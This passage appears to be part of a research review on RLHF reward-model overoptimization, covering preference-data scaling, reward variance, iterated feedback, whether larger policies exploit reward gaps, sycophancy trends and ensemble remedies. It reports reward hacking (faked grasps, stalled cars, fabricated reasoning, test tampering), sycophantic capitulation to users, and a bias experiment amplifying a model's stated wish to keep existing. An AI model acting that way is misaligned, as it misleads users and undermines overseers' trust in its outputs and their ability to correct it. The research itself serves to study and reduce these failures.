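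More feedback can make a reward model learn a bias in the data more precisely. The WebGPT data shows a slight preference for longer answers, equivalent to a score difference of 0.23. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality, so a perfect reward model would ignore this preference. With only 100 comparisons, a reward model's estimate of the difference would usually fall between −0.16 and 0.64, so it might well miss the preference altogether. With 10,000, the estimate would usually fall between 0.19 and 0.27.

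More generally, for an estimate of this kind,

average squared error = (shared bias)² + (variance of one comparison) / M

The first term, the shared bias, is 0.052, and the second is about 4/M, where M is the number of comparisons. They are equal at about 77 comparisons, and at 10,000 the shared bias accounts for more than 99% of the error. A real reward model has to learn many features at once and needs far more data to reach that point, but more comparisons from the same raters still reduce only the second term.

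A larger reward model has the same limitation, because greater capacity helps it fit whatever raters choose. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. If raters can't see the difference, more of their judgments will reward the same trick. In Shapira and colleagues' model, the advantage for agreement remains even with unlimited comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) follows a systematic shift in raters' judgments through each stage of training and finds that it can persist into the reward model and change which answers the policy favors. No one has yet measured how large this effect is in real systems.

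### Fifteen million votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba and Fudan University, is the largest test of these ideas on human judgments. The researchers trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. They tracked how well each model predicted the preferred answer on other test sets as its training data grew.

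| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding deliberate flaws, such as a planted error or an off-topic answer | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Choosing the correct answer in coding, mathematics and other checkable tasks | No improvement | Weak improvement on two tests, decline on some harder ones | Improved |
| Predicting the preferences of Arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

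The paper is therefore broadly right to conclude that objective tests scale and subjective ones don't, but the result for objective tests depends on model size. The smallest model learned nothing useful about correctness from 15 million comparisons. More data helped reliably only when the model was large enough to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The second half needs a qualification too, because style was part of the problem. As the models grew, they relied less on length and formatting, while Arena voters and GPT-4 continued to reward both. When the researchers adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the human preferences, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's. More training data still didn't help.

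Models may still be able to learn subjective preferences from more data, since the training votes and the test preferences came from different groups of people. If Stack Exchange users value brevity more than Arena voters do, learning the Stack Exchange users' preferences more exactly will not improve predictions about Arena voters, and may make them worse. A cleaner test would draw both sets of comparisons from the same people. Random disagreement among the test raters also limits how accurate any prediction can be, but it wouldn't by itself explain why some models got worse.

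Further training on more conventional preference data shows a similar contrast. After training on about 7,000 comparisons, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model predicted 63% of Arena votes and chose the correct answer to 71% of mathematics problems. A 72-billion-parameter model trained first on the forum votes and then on roughly 800,000 other comparisons scored 69% and 83%. The models differed in both size and training, so the gains can't be attributed to either alone, but accuracy rose about twice as much on the mathematics problems as on the votes.

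The training runs also show some of the reward models' own errors shrinking. At first, the models' predictions depended on length much more than the voters' choices did. Very early in training, one model predicted 82% of comparisons correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose slowly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models' reliance on length tended to fall as size and data increased, but it stayed above the voters' own. Scale was correcting the exaggeration that Singhal and colleagues had found in small reward models, but it created no pressure for the models to rely on length less than the voters did.

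Whether this counts as progress depends on how the answers are judged. Wang, Lin and colleagues used their reward models to choose among 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter assistant and had language models judge the chosen answers. On Arena Hard, where the judge was instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where the judge favored long answers, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after only 600,000 comparisons, because further training led it to choose shorter answers.

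### Better labels

Changing how people produce labels can help more than adding labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources, many of them labeled by language models. In an early experiment, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small, carefully selected training set did not improve the reward model. When they filtered the new data first, performance kept rising. About 290,000 of the selected comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters, in average score across six benchmarks.

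They also tested which kind of checking mattered by having the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. They then measured how much each set improved a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had to work with | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needed | 1.1 |
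| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

The smallest improvement may not be a real effect, since reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points even before the new labels. The largest is harder to dismiss. In that condition, annotators had to search the web to check facts and have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. These checks let raters see mistakes they would otherwise have missed. In a separate experiment, filtering with language models alone improved the score by only 0.1 points.

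Performance improved again when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in discarded pairs and put those pairs back in the training data. Reversing random labels would have made no difference, so most of these labels were probably wrong.

Careful selection also reduced the influence of style. On questions where the wrong answer had the more appealing style, the earlier 70-billion-parameter model chose correctly 54% of the time and the new 8-billion-parameter model 86.5%. Size still helped when the data were the same. Average scores for four models from one family rose from 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 with 8 billion. But each doubling added less, and better data let the second-smallest of these models outscore the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, which averaged 73.8.

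### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Most of these results are benchmark scores, but developers want better policies, and the two are less closely linked than one might expect. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, were associated with worse results after RLHF.

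*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder replacement for the RewardBench benchmark. In most of its sections, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on it, then used each one to choose among 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87.

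The results were different with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones.

Some top-scoring reward models did much worse. These had started from a different version of the underlying language model than the policy had, or had learned from comparisons on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

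Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy gives either a good answer, with probability p, or a bad one. Training pushes it toward the good answer with a strength of p(1 − p) times the difference in score. When both answers are equally likely, scores of 1 and 0 produce a push of 0.25. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 produce a push of 0.0025, which is a hundred times weaker, although both reward models rank the answers correctly.

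Rescaling the scores would fix this example, but not always the real problem. A reward model may use most of its range to separate terrible answers from passable ones, which leaves little to separate the policy's own answers if they are all at least passable. Reward variance measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers are spread. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

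Their main experiment used a public reward model as the gold standard and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers from an existing dataset. They also made a sixth, artificial reward model that ranked every answer correctly but put the scores closer together. The table shows four of the six.

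| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the artificial model raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. The improvement was negatively correlated with accuracy alone, partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate model designed to produce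 slow improvement. The comparison covered only seven reward functions, so these correlations are imprecise.

Accuracy still matters over a longer run. With an inaccurate reward model, the gold reward levels off sooner and may then fall. Accuracy matters more for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that method. This fits the results of Malik and colleagues, who found a strong correlation for best-of-n and a weak one for PPO.

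The last column of the table shows how benchmarks can be misleading. A typical benchmark, like that dataset, contains other models' answers. On that dataset, the reward model that had never seen the policy's answers ranked best of the five trained models, but it was the least accurate on the policy's answers, which it would have to score in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

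### Fresh feedback on the policy's own answers

These results favor collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers, and collecting new ones as the policy changes. Aouad and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to this strategy, because it assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose which answers to compare.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with simulated raters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and optimized a policy against it. The trained models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the proxy.

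In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained under every approach.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. Part of that advantage came from the larger dataset, but using only the newest comparisons also beat a single round by a wide margin, so fresh answers helped too. Restarting the policy from its original state each time was also important. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it sometimes failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

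Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts diminishing returns. Together, k rounds add an amount proportional to log k, so the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Wolf and colleagues' results follow roughly the same pattern, but they don't test the formula because it assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped.

The simulated raters in this experiment had no biases, since their judgments defined quality. Real raters would correct only the errors they can recognize. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people, GPT-4 and public reward models all prefer certain formats, and warns that training on a policy's own fresh answers can greatly amplify these preferences. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers contain a list and each round of training multiplies the odds of a list by 2.7. If each round continues from the last, the share rises to 54%, 76% and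 then 89%. If each round restarts from the original policy, the share reaches 54% every time, so the bias remains but does not compound.

Feedback on a model's own answers can even strengthen a habit that raters dislike. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that about half its answers to prompts containing "can you" were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were worse and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. The figures from a survey of human raters were similar, at 36% and 1.3%.

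The raters chose answers for their quality, but the labels did not record the reason for each choice. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of similar answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, it preferred the answer that didn't mention AI in 79.4% of cases. The reward model trained on its rankings preferred the answer that mentioned AI in 76.9% of its own test pairs. PPO raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to almost 100%, and best-of-n sampling with n = 16 raised it from 20% to 60%. In further experiments, best-of-n amplified nine other tendencies, including promoting Coca-Cola, claiming that one sex is superior, and expressing a wish to keep existing.

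A better reward model would not necessarily prevent this. Hahm and colleagues tried reward models from elsewhere that had no preference for the word "AI", and best-of-n still made it more common because these models chose the better answers, which were the ones that mentioned AI. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the two kinds of answer equally good. Repeating the cycle of feedback and training reduced the bias but also reduced the improvement in quality.

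The researchers deliberately built the link between the word and quality into the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models have such a link. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, which spread along with a playful style, suggest that weaker links can arise by accident.

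## Do larger policies exploit the gap more?

A larger policy might be better at finding answers that score well without being good. It might also give better answers from the start, so exploits would raise its score less. Researchers have found both patterns, probably because only some exploits take skill.

### Smaller gains from the same reward model

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, and later repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although the researchers had thought the larger one might overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy started with better answers, improved less, and moved a shorter distance from its starting point in the same number of training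 steps.

Simple noise can produce a similar pattern. In the earlier example, the best-scoring of 147 answers had an average score of 3.7 and an average quality of 1.9. Suppose a larger policy's answers are better on average but more alike, so that the standard deviation of their quality is 0.7 instead of 1. The best-scoring answer now has an average score of 3.2 and an average quality of 1.1, both measured from the new average. The gain in quality falls by more than 40%, while the gap between score and quality grows only slightly.

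Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies gained less from RLHF. They compared policies with 9 billion, 32 billion and about 200 billion parameters, using a reward model of fixed size. They measured results on reasoning tests, so their finding doesn't depend on a gold reward model. But a smaller gain isn't evidence of more exploitation, because the larger policies may have had less room to improve, or the reward model may have been too weak to tell their good answers from very good ones.

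When Rafailov and colleagues trained models with direct preference optimization and two related methods, the smaller models clearly exploited the gap more. With the same penalty settings, the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved much further from its starting point, and its summaries began to worsen almost immediately. The largest model, with 6.9 billion, produced summaries that showed little or no decline with one of the three methods.

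Length also explained much more of the variation in the smallest model's implicit scores than in the other two models' scores. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features.

With these methods, the policy learns the preferences itself, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. The result fits the finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit, but it can't show what would happen if only the policy grew.

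### When more capable agents did worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found the opposite pattern in simulations of highway traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, each meant to represent a true reward, and trained agents of different sizes on the proxies. The largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

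In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these five, the true reward dropped abruptly once the agents passed a certain size.

One of the abrupt drops came from a traffic simulation in which an agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal was to keep the average travel time low, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose there are 20 cars, and merging slows all of them to 27 meters per second. If one car stays on the ramp instead and the other 19 drive at 30, the average speed is 28.5, so the proxy favors leaving that car on the ramp.

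In the epidemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward penalized the early restrictions as politically damaging.

Whether the glucose result counts as a failure depends more on the choice of true goal. Larger agents gave more insulin and reduced the patient's medical risk, which the proxy rewarded. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. At the prices they used, avoiding one emergency visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin. The larger agents' treatment still cost more overall, though a doctor might reasonably prefer it.

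Greater size sometimes helped. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised both rewards.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their environments, even for trained agents, so a positive correlation did not rule out a harmful exploit.

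These agents were small networks that learned from hand-written rules instead of human ratings. They had no pretrained policy to start from, so a larger network mainly meant a more skillful agent. In RLHF, a larger policy also starts with better answers, which can lead it to exploit the gap less.

### Easy exploits and difficult ones

The results may differ because training with a KL penalty reweights the answers a policy already gives, so the policy's size affects the result through the answers it gave before training.

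Suppose an exploit scores 5 higher than a policy's other answers and the penalty is 1 per nat. Training then multiplies the odds of the exploit by about 148. If the starting policy produces the exploit once in 10,000 answers, the trained policy will produce it 1.5% of the time, but if it starts at once in 100, the share rises to 60%.

A smaller policy is probably more likely to start with crude exploits such as repetition or pointless refusals, while a larger one is more likely to produce a plausible false proof or a program written to pass a particular set of tests. Increasing a policy's size could therefore reduce the first kind of exploit and increase the second. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang et al.) hypothesizes that as capabilities grow, exploitation moves from surface features such as length to fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the evaluator and tampering with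 the tests themselves.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a fairly crude exploit in models that read images as well as text. The researchers trained four sizes of one model to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favored refusals. Another also looked for keywords from a reference answer. These rewards were automated rules, not human ratings. A much larger model from the same family then judged whether each answer had exploited the reward, and whether it was better or worse than the answer given before reinforcement learning.

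| Parameters | Answers that exploited the form-only reward | Answers that exploited the keyword reward | Answers worse than before, keyword reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Larger policies exploited the gap less under both rewards, but on this task the exploitation rate was still 11.9% in the best condition. With the form-only reward, 54.9% of answers were worse than before training even at 32 billion parameters. With the keyword reward, average quality improved at every size, although more than a quarter of the largest model's answers got worse.

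The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, the researchers gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. With DAPO, exploitation fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With RLOO, the share of harmless questions that received worse answers rose from 79.5% to 86.1%. All the models came from one family, and the judge may have shared some of their weaknesses.

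### Does sycophancy grow with size?

Some of the most widely cited evidence that larger models behave worse concerns sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues showed models a short biography of a user who expressed an opinion, then asked the models whether they agreed with a related claim. One user, Alice, was a researcher who rejected the claim that most recent work on text generation was on the wrong track. According to the blogger nostalgebraist's account of the results in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), larger models agreed with the user dramatically more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and even base models, which had received none, tended to agree.

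If that result were general, approval training could not be the main source of sycophancy. But nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found agreement close to the 50% expected by chance, with no increase at larger sizes. One large base model, davinci, agreed 53.7% of the time, and a newer one, davinci-002, agreed 53.5%. An OpenAI researcher replied that base GPT-4 agreed 56.7% of the time. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic, while the earlier text-davinci-001 was much less so.

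In the discussion that followed, one of the original researchers suggested the two analyses had used different statistics. Someone else noticed nostalgebraist had left a few words out of the prompt. Correcting for either made little difference. The base models were trained on different text, which may explain the conflict, but nobody in the discussion established the cause.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families at different stages of training. It distinguished deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", from giving up an answer when the user objects to it. Earlier studies had often treated these as one behavior.

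Every base model's answers already shifted toward claims in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But much of this effect came from merely mentioning an option. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" moved answers toward B at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did.

The tendency to give up an answer when challenged came mostly from post-training. When the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models usually kept a correct answer. Every post-trained model gave up its answer more often than its base model, even when the researchers compared answers in which the two had been equally confident. The increase began before preference training. In one family, capitulation peaked after supervised fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it, while in another, it rose at every stage.

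The distinction helps explain why studies of pretrained models and studies of assistants reached different conclusions. It doesn't settle the dispute between Perez and nostalgebraist, because both placed the user's opinion in the prompt.

The same study also shows why a lower rate of changed answers can be misleading. A model switches to the user's answer only if

push ≥ lead

where the lead is how strongly the model favored its own answer over the user's, and the push is how much the user's claim reduces that lead. Both are differences in log-odds. A model with a lead of 1 and a push of 2 changes its answer. A model with a lead of 4 and a push of 3 does not, although the claim influenced it more. Later training increased leads by a factor of about 2 to 20 but usually improved accuracy by only a few percentage points. The models therefore held their wrong answers more firmly too.

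De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, used the same idea to study the effect of size in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested each model on factual questions it could answer correctly without pressure. On average, the models switched to a false answer 17% of the time when a user was very unsure of it, 47% when the user was very sure, and 55% when an expert endorsed it. Mentioning the user's profession without suggesting an answer had almost no effect.

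Size was the main predictor of how vulnerable a model was. Instruction tuning could make small models more vulnerable, but it usually made large ones more robust. Among base models, the lead grew with size, but the push also grew slightly. Among instruction-tuned models, the lead grew faster with size and the push shrank. Larger assistants were therefore usually less sycophantic in this test, the reverse of the trend in Perez and colleagues' opinion questions.

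Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that size had less effect when they extended their test to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Their smallest models had about 7 billion, so their comparison left out the very small models that De Marez and colleagues found to be weakest.

Some apparent progress against sycophancy may reflect a general tendency to update less on what others say. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopted one endorsed by a source described as reliable. Models that adopted the user's position less often also tended to adopt the source's position less often.

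### Sycophancy in newer models

The early results came from models that are now several generations old. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They sent each model two opening messages about each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The two messages leaned opposite ways. A language model then counted the arguments in each reply for and against the user's leaning.

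All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year was well within the margin of error. The researchers retested three models with more or less reasoning before the answer and found no consistent difference.

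This is good evidence against a steady rise in one form of sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. Newer models also differ in their training, and developers have worked to reduce sycophancy since the GPT-4o update. Greater size could have made policies more prone to sycophancy while better training canceled the effect. The test also covered only first replies, and giving one-sided advice about a choice is different from endorsing a false statement.

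Within one company's models, the trend can reverse from one generation to the next. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. The scale ran from 1 (none) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise).

| Generation | Smaller model (Flash) | Larger model (Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.43 | not tested |
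| Gemini 2.5 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.53 | 1.46 |

The larger model was more sycophantic in one generation and slightly less in the next. The best Gemini 3.0 version scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it also served as the judge, so its score warrants caution. A judge from another company gave somewhat lower scores overall, and the human check used five raters, four of whom were Keough and members of his family. The rise in Gemini 2.5 is large enough to be credible, but the differences between the other versions are too small.

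Rankings also depend on which kind of sycophancy a test measures. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite order. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least sycophantic on a test of social behavior such as validating the user. Researchers who claim that sycophancy rises or falls with scale therefore need to specify which behavior they mean.

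### Can raters keep up with better answers?

Even if larger policies exploit reward model error no more than smaller ones, rating error could still grow. As answers improve, the obvious mistakes disappear and the remaining ones may be harder to find. Wen and colleagues showed that people accepted more wrong answers after a flawed form of RLHF, but they compared models of the same size before and after training. To measure the effect of capability, researchers would need to give raters answers with known errors from models of several sizes.

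More recent evidence suggests that people can learn even from slanted advice. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions with or without a chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, even though it favored arguments for the answer people already leaned toward. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people rated it slightly less useful and were slightly less willing to use it again. But the experiment didn't test whether people noticed specific mistakes. People also became more confident in their decisions, including those with no correct answer.

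A simple calculation shows how better answers could weaken the training signal for truth. Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, finds the error with probability c, and otherwise guesses. The rater chooses the correct answer with probability

c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

The table uses invented figures for three policies, each with rarer but harder-to-find errors than the last. The last row shows the score advantage that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn for correctness from the rater's choices.

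| | Weak policy | Stronger policy | Very strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Errors the rater finds | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| Answers with an error the rater misses | 12% | 8% | about 1% |
| Comparisons of a correct answer with an incorrect one | 42% | 18% | 2% |
| Correct answer chosen in those comparisons | 80% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Score advantage for correctness | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

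Users of the very strong policy are better off because they encounter far fewer undetected errors. But its raters provide much less information about correctness, and their other preferences may not weaken in the same way. In the WebGPT comparisons, the preference for longer answers was equivalent to a score advantage of 0.23. If this preference stayed constant, it would outweigh correctness once raters found fewer than about 11% of errors. Hurried raters could conceivably find that few, since Hosking and colleagues' workers reported factual errors in assertive answers at about 9% of the researchers' rate.

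The model's confidence may not help raters find its errors. In Yao, Parihar and colleagues' tests, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 89% or more, well above their accuracy. These probabilities were for multiple-choice letters, and a written answer can still sound uncertain. But if its wording is overconfident too, its tone will be a poor guide to which claims a rater should check.

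Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policies can't show whether this happens, because the gold model that stood in for human raters by definition never missed an error. The gold model also had 6 billion parameters, as many as the larger policy, and may have been unable to judge some of that policy's better answers.

Two sizes are also too few to reveal a threshold. Gao and colleagues' larger policy was only five times the size of the smaller, whereas Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes by testing sizes that differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Both policies could have been too small to carry out a more difficult exploit. Finding the threshold for human raters would take policies of many sizes, raters with realistic limits on their time, and questions whose correct answers the researchers know independently.

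## Which remedies reduce exploitation, and by how much?

The right remedy depends on which error a policy is exploiting. A better reward model also predicts raters' mistakes more accurately, and better raters can't stop a reward model from misjudging kinds of answers nobody has rated. Two familiar remedies only partly address reward model error. A KL penalty works much like early stopping, and repeated rounds of feedback delay overoptimization without ending it. Other remedies change how developers compute the score, how people rate answers, or whether ratings supply the reward at all.

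### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random settings make partly different mistakes. An ensemble scores each answer with several of them, so that one model's mistake counts for less. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the average score
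- the lowest score
- the average score − λ · (variance of the scores)

λ sets how much disagreement among the reward models lowers an answer's score. Suppose five reward models score an exploit at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score an honest answer at 1.5. The exploit wins if answers are ranked by their average score (2 against 1.5) but loses if they are ranked by their lowest score (1 against 1.5). It also loses under the third rule with λ = 0.5, because its variance of 4 reduces its score to 0, while the honest answer's score stays at 1.5.

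Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with smaller public models, and in some runs they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n sampling, with n up to 12,500, ensembles of five reward models achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than the single-model average with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but plain averaging still did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

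An ensemble also takes fewer computing resources than a larger reward model, since its members can start from the same pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced these further by putting three scoring layers on one shared model, which did about as well as three separate reward models.

These experiments suited ensembles well, because the labels contained either no mistakes or random ones. A simple calculation shows how much less ensembles help when their models share errors. In the earlier example of choosing among 147 answers, the reward model's errors cut the chosen answer's average quality from 2.6 to 1.9. Averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise it to 2.4. If half of the error variance were shared by all the models, five of them would reach only 2.1, and an unlimited number only 2.2.

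### Mistakes that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on real human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times to make reward models. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models built from different pretrained copies each scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time.

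Ensembles of reward models also worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. The ensembles also did better when a separate language model was the judge, but its judgments showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

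Some exploits survived even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against such an ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

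The researchers suggest that ensembles are good at detecting uncertainty near their training data, but that far from it all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores would then agree, so a penalty for disagreement would have no effect.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a version of this result. Suppose a developer draws n reward models at random from a training process and averages them. As n grows, the quality of the ideally trained policy approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if the process's average reward model is correct, but if that model is biased, enlarging the ensemble only makes the policy follow the bias more exactly.

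### Caution about unfamiliar answers

Best-of-n sampling uses one number for two purposes. A larger n makes it more likely that the batch contains an excellent answer, and also more likely that it contains one with a large error in its favor. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two by sampling many answers but limiting how much any one of them can gain. Their method multiplies an answer's original probability by

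max(0, (r − c) / β)

where r is its score, β sets the degree of caution, and c is a cutoff chosen so that the new probabilities sum to one. Above the cutoff, an answer's weight grows in proportion to its score, whereas under the usual KL penalty it grows exponentially.

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the cautious method can't make any answer more than 11 times as likely as before. Suppose one answer in 100,000 has a perfect score that it doesn't deserve. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers will return it about 8% of the time, while the cautious method will return it at most about 0.01% of the time, however many answers it samples. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for a given β, the method's answers have a guaranteed minimum quality that doesn't fall as the number of samples grows. This minimum depends on how accurately the reward model scores ordinary answers and how often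 the policy already produces good ones.

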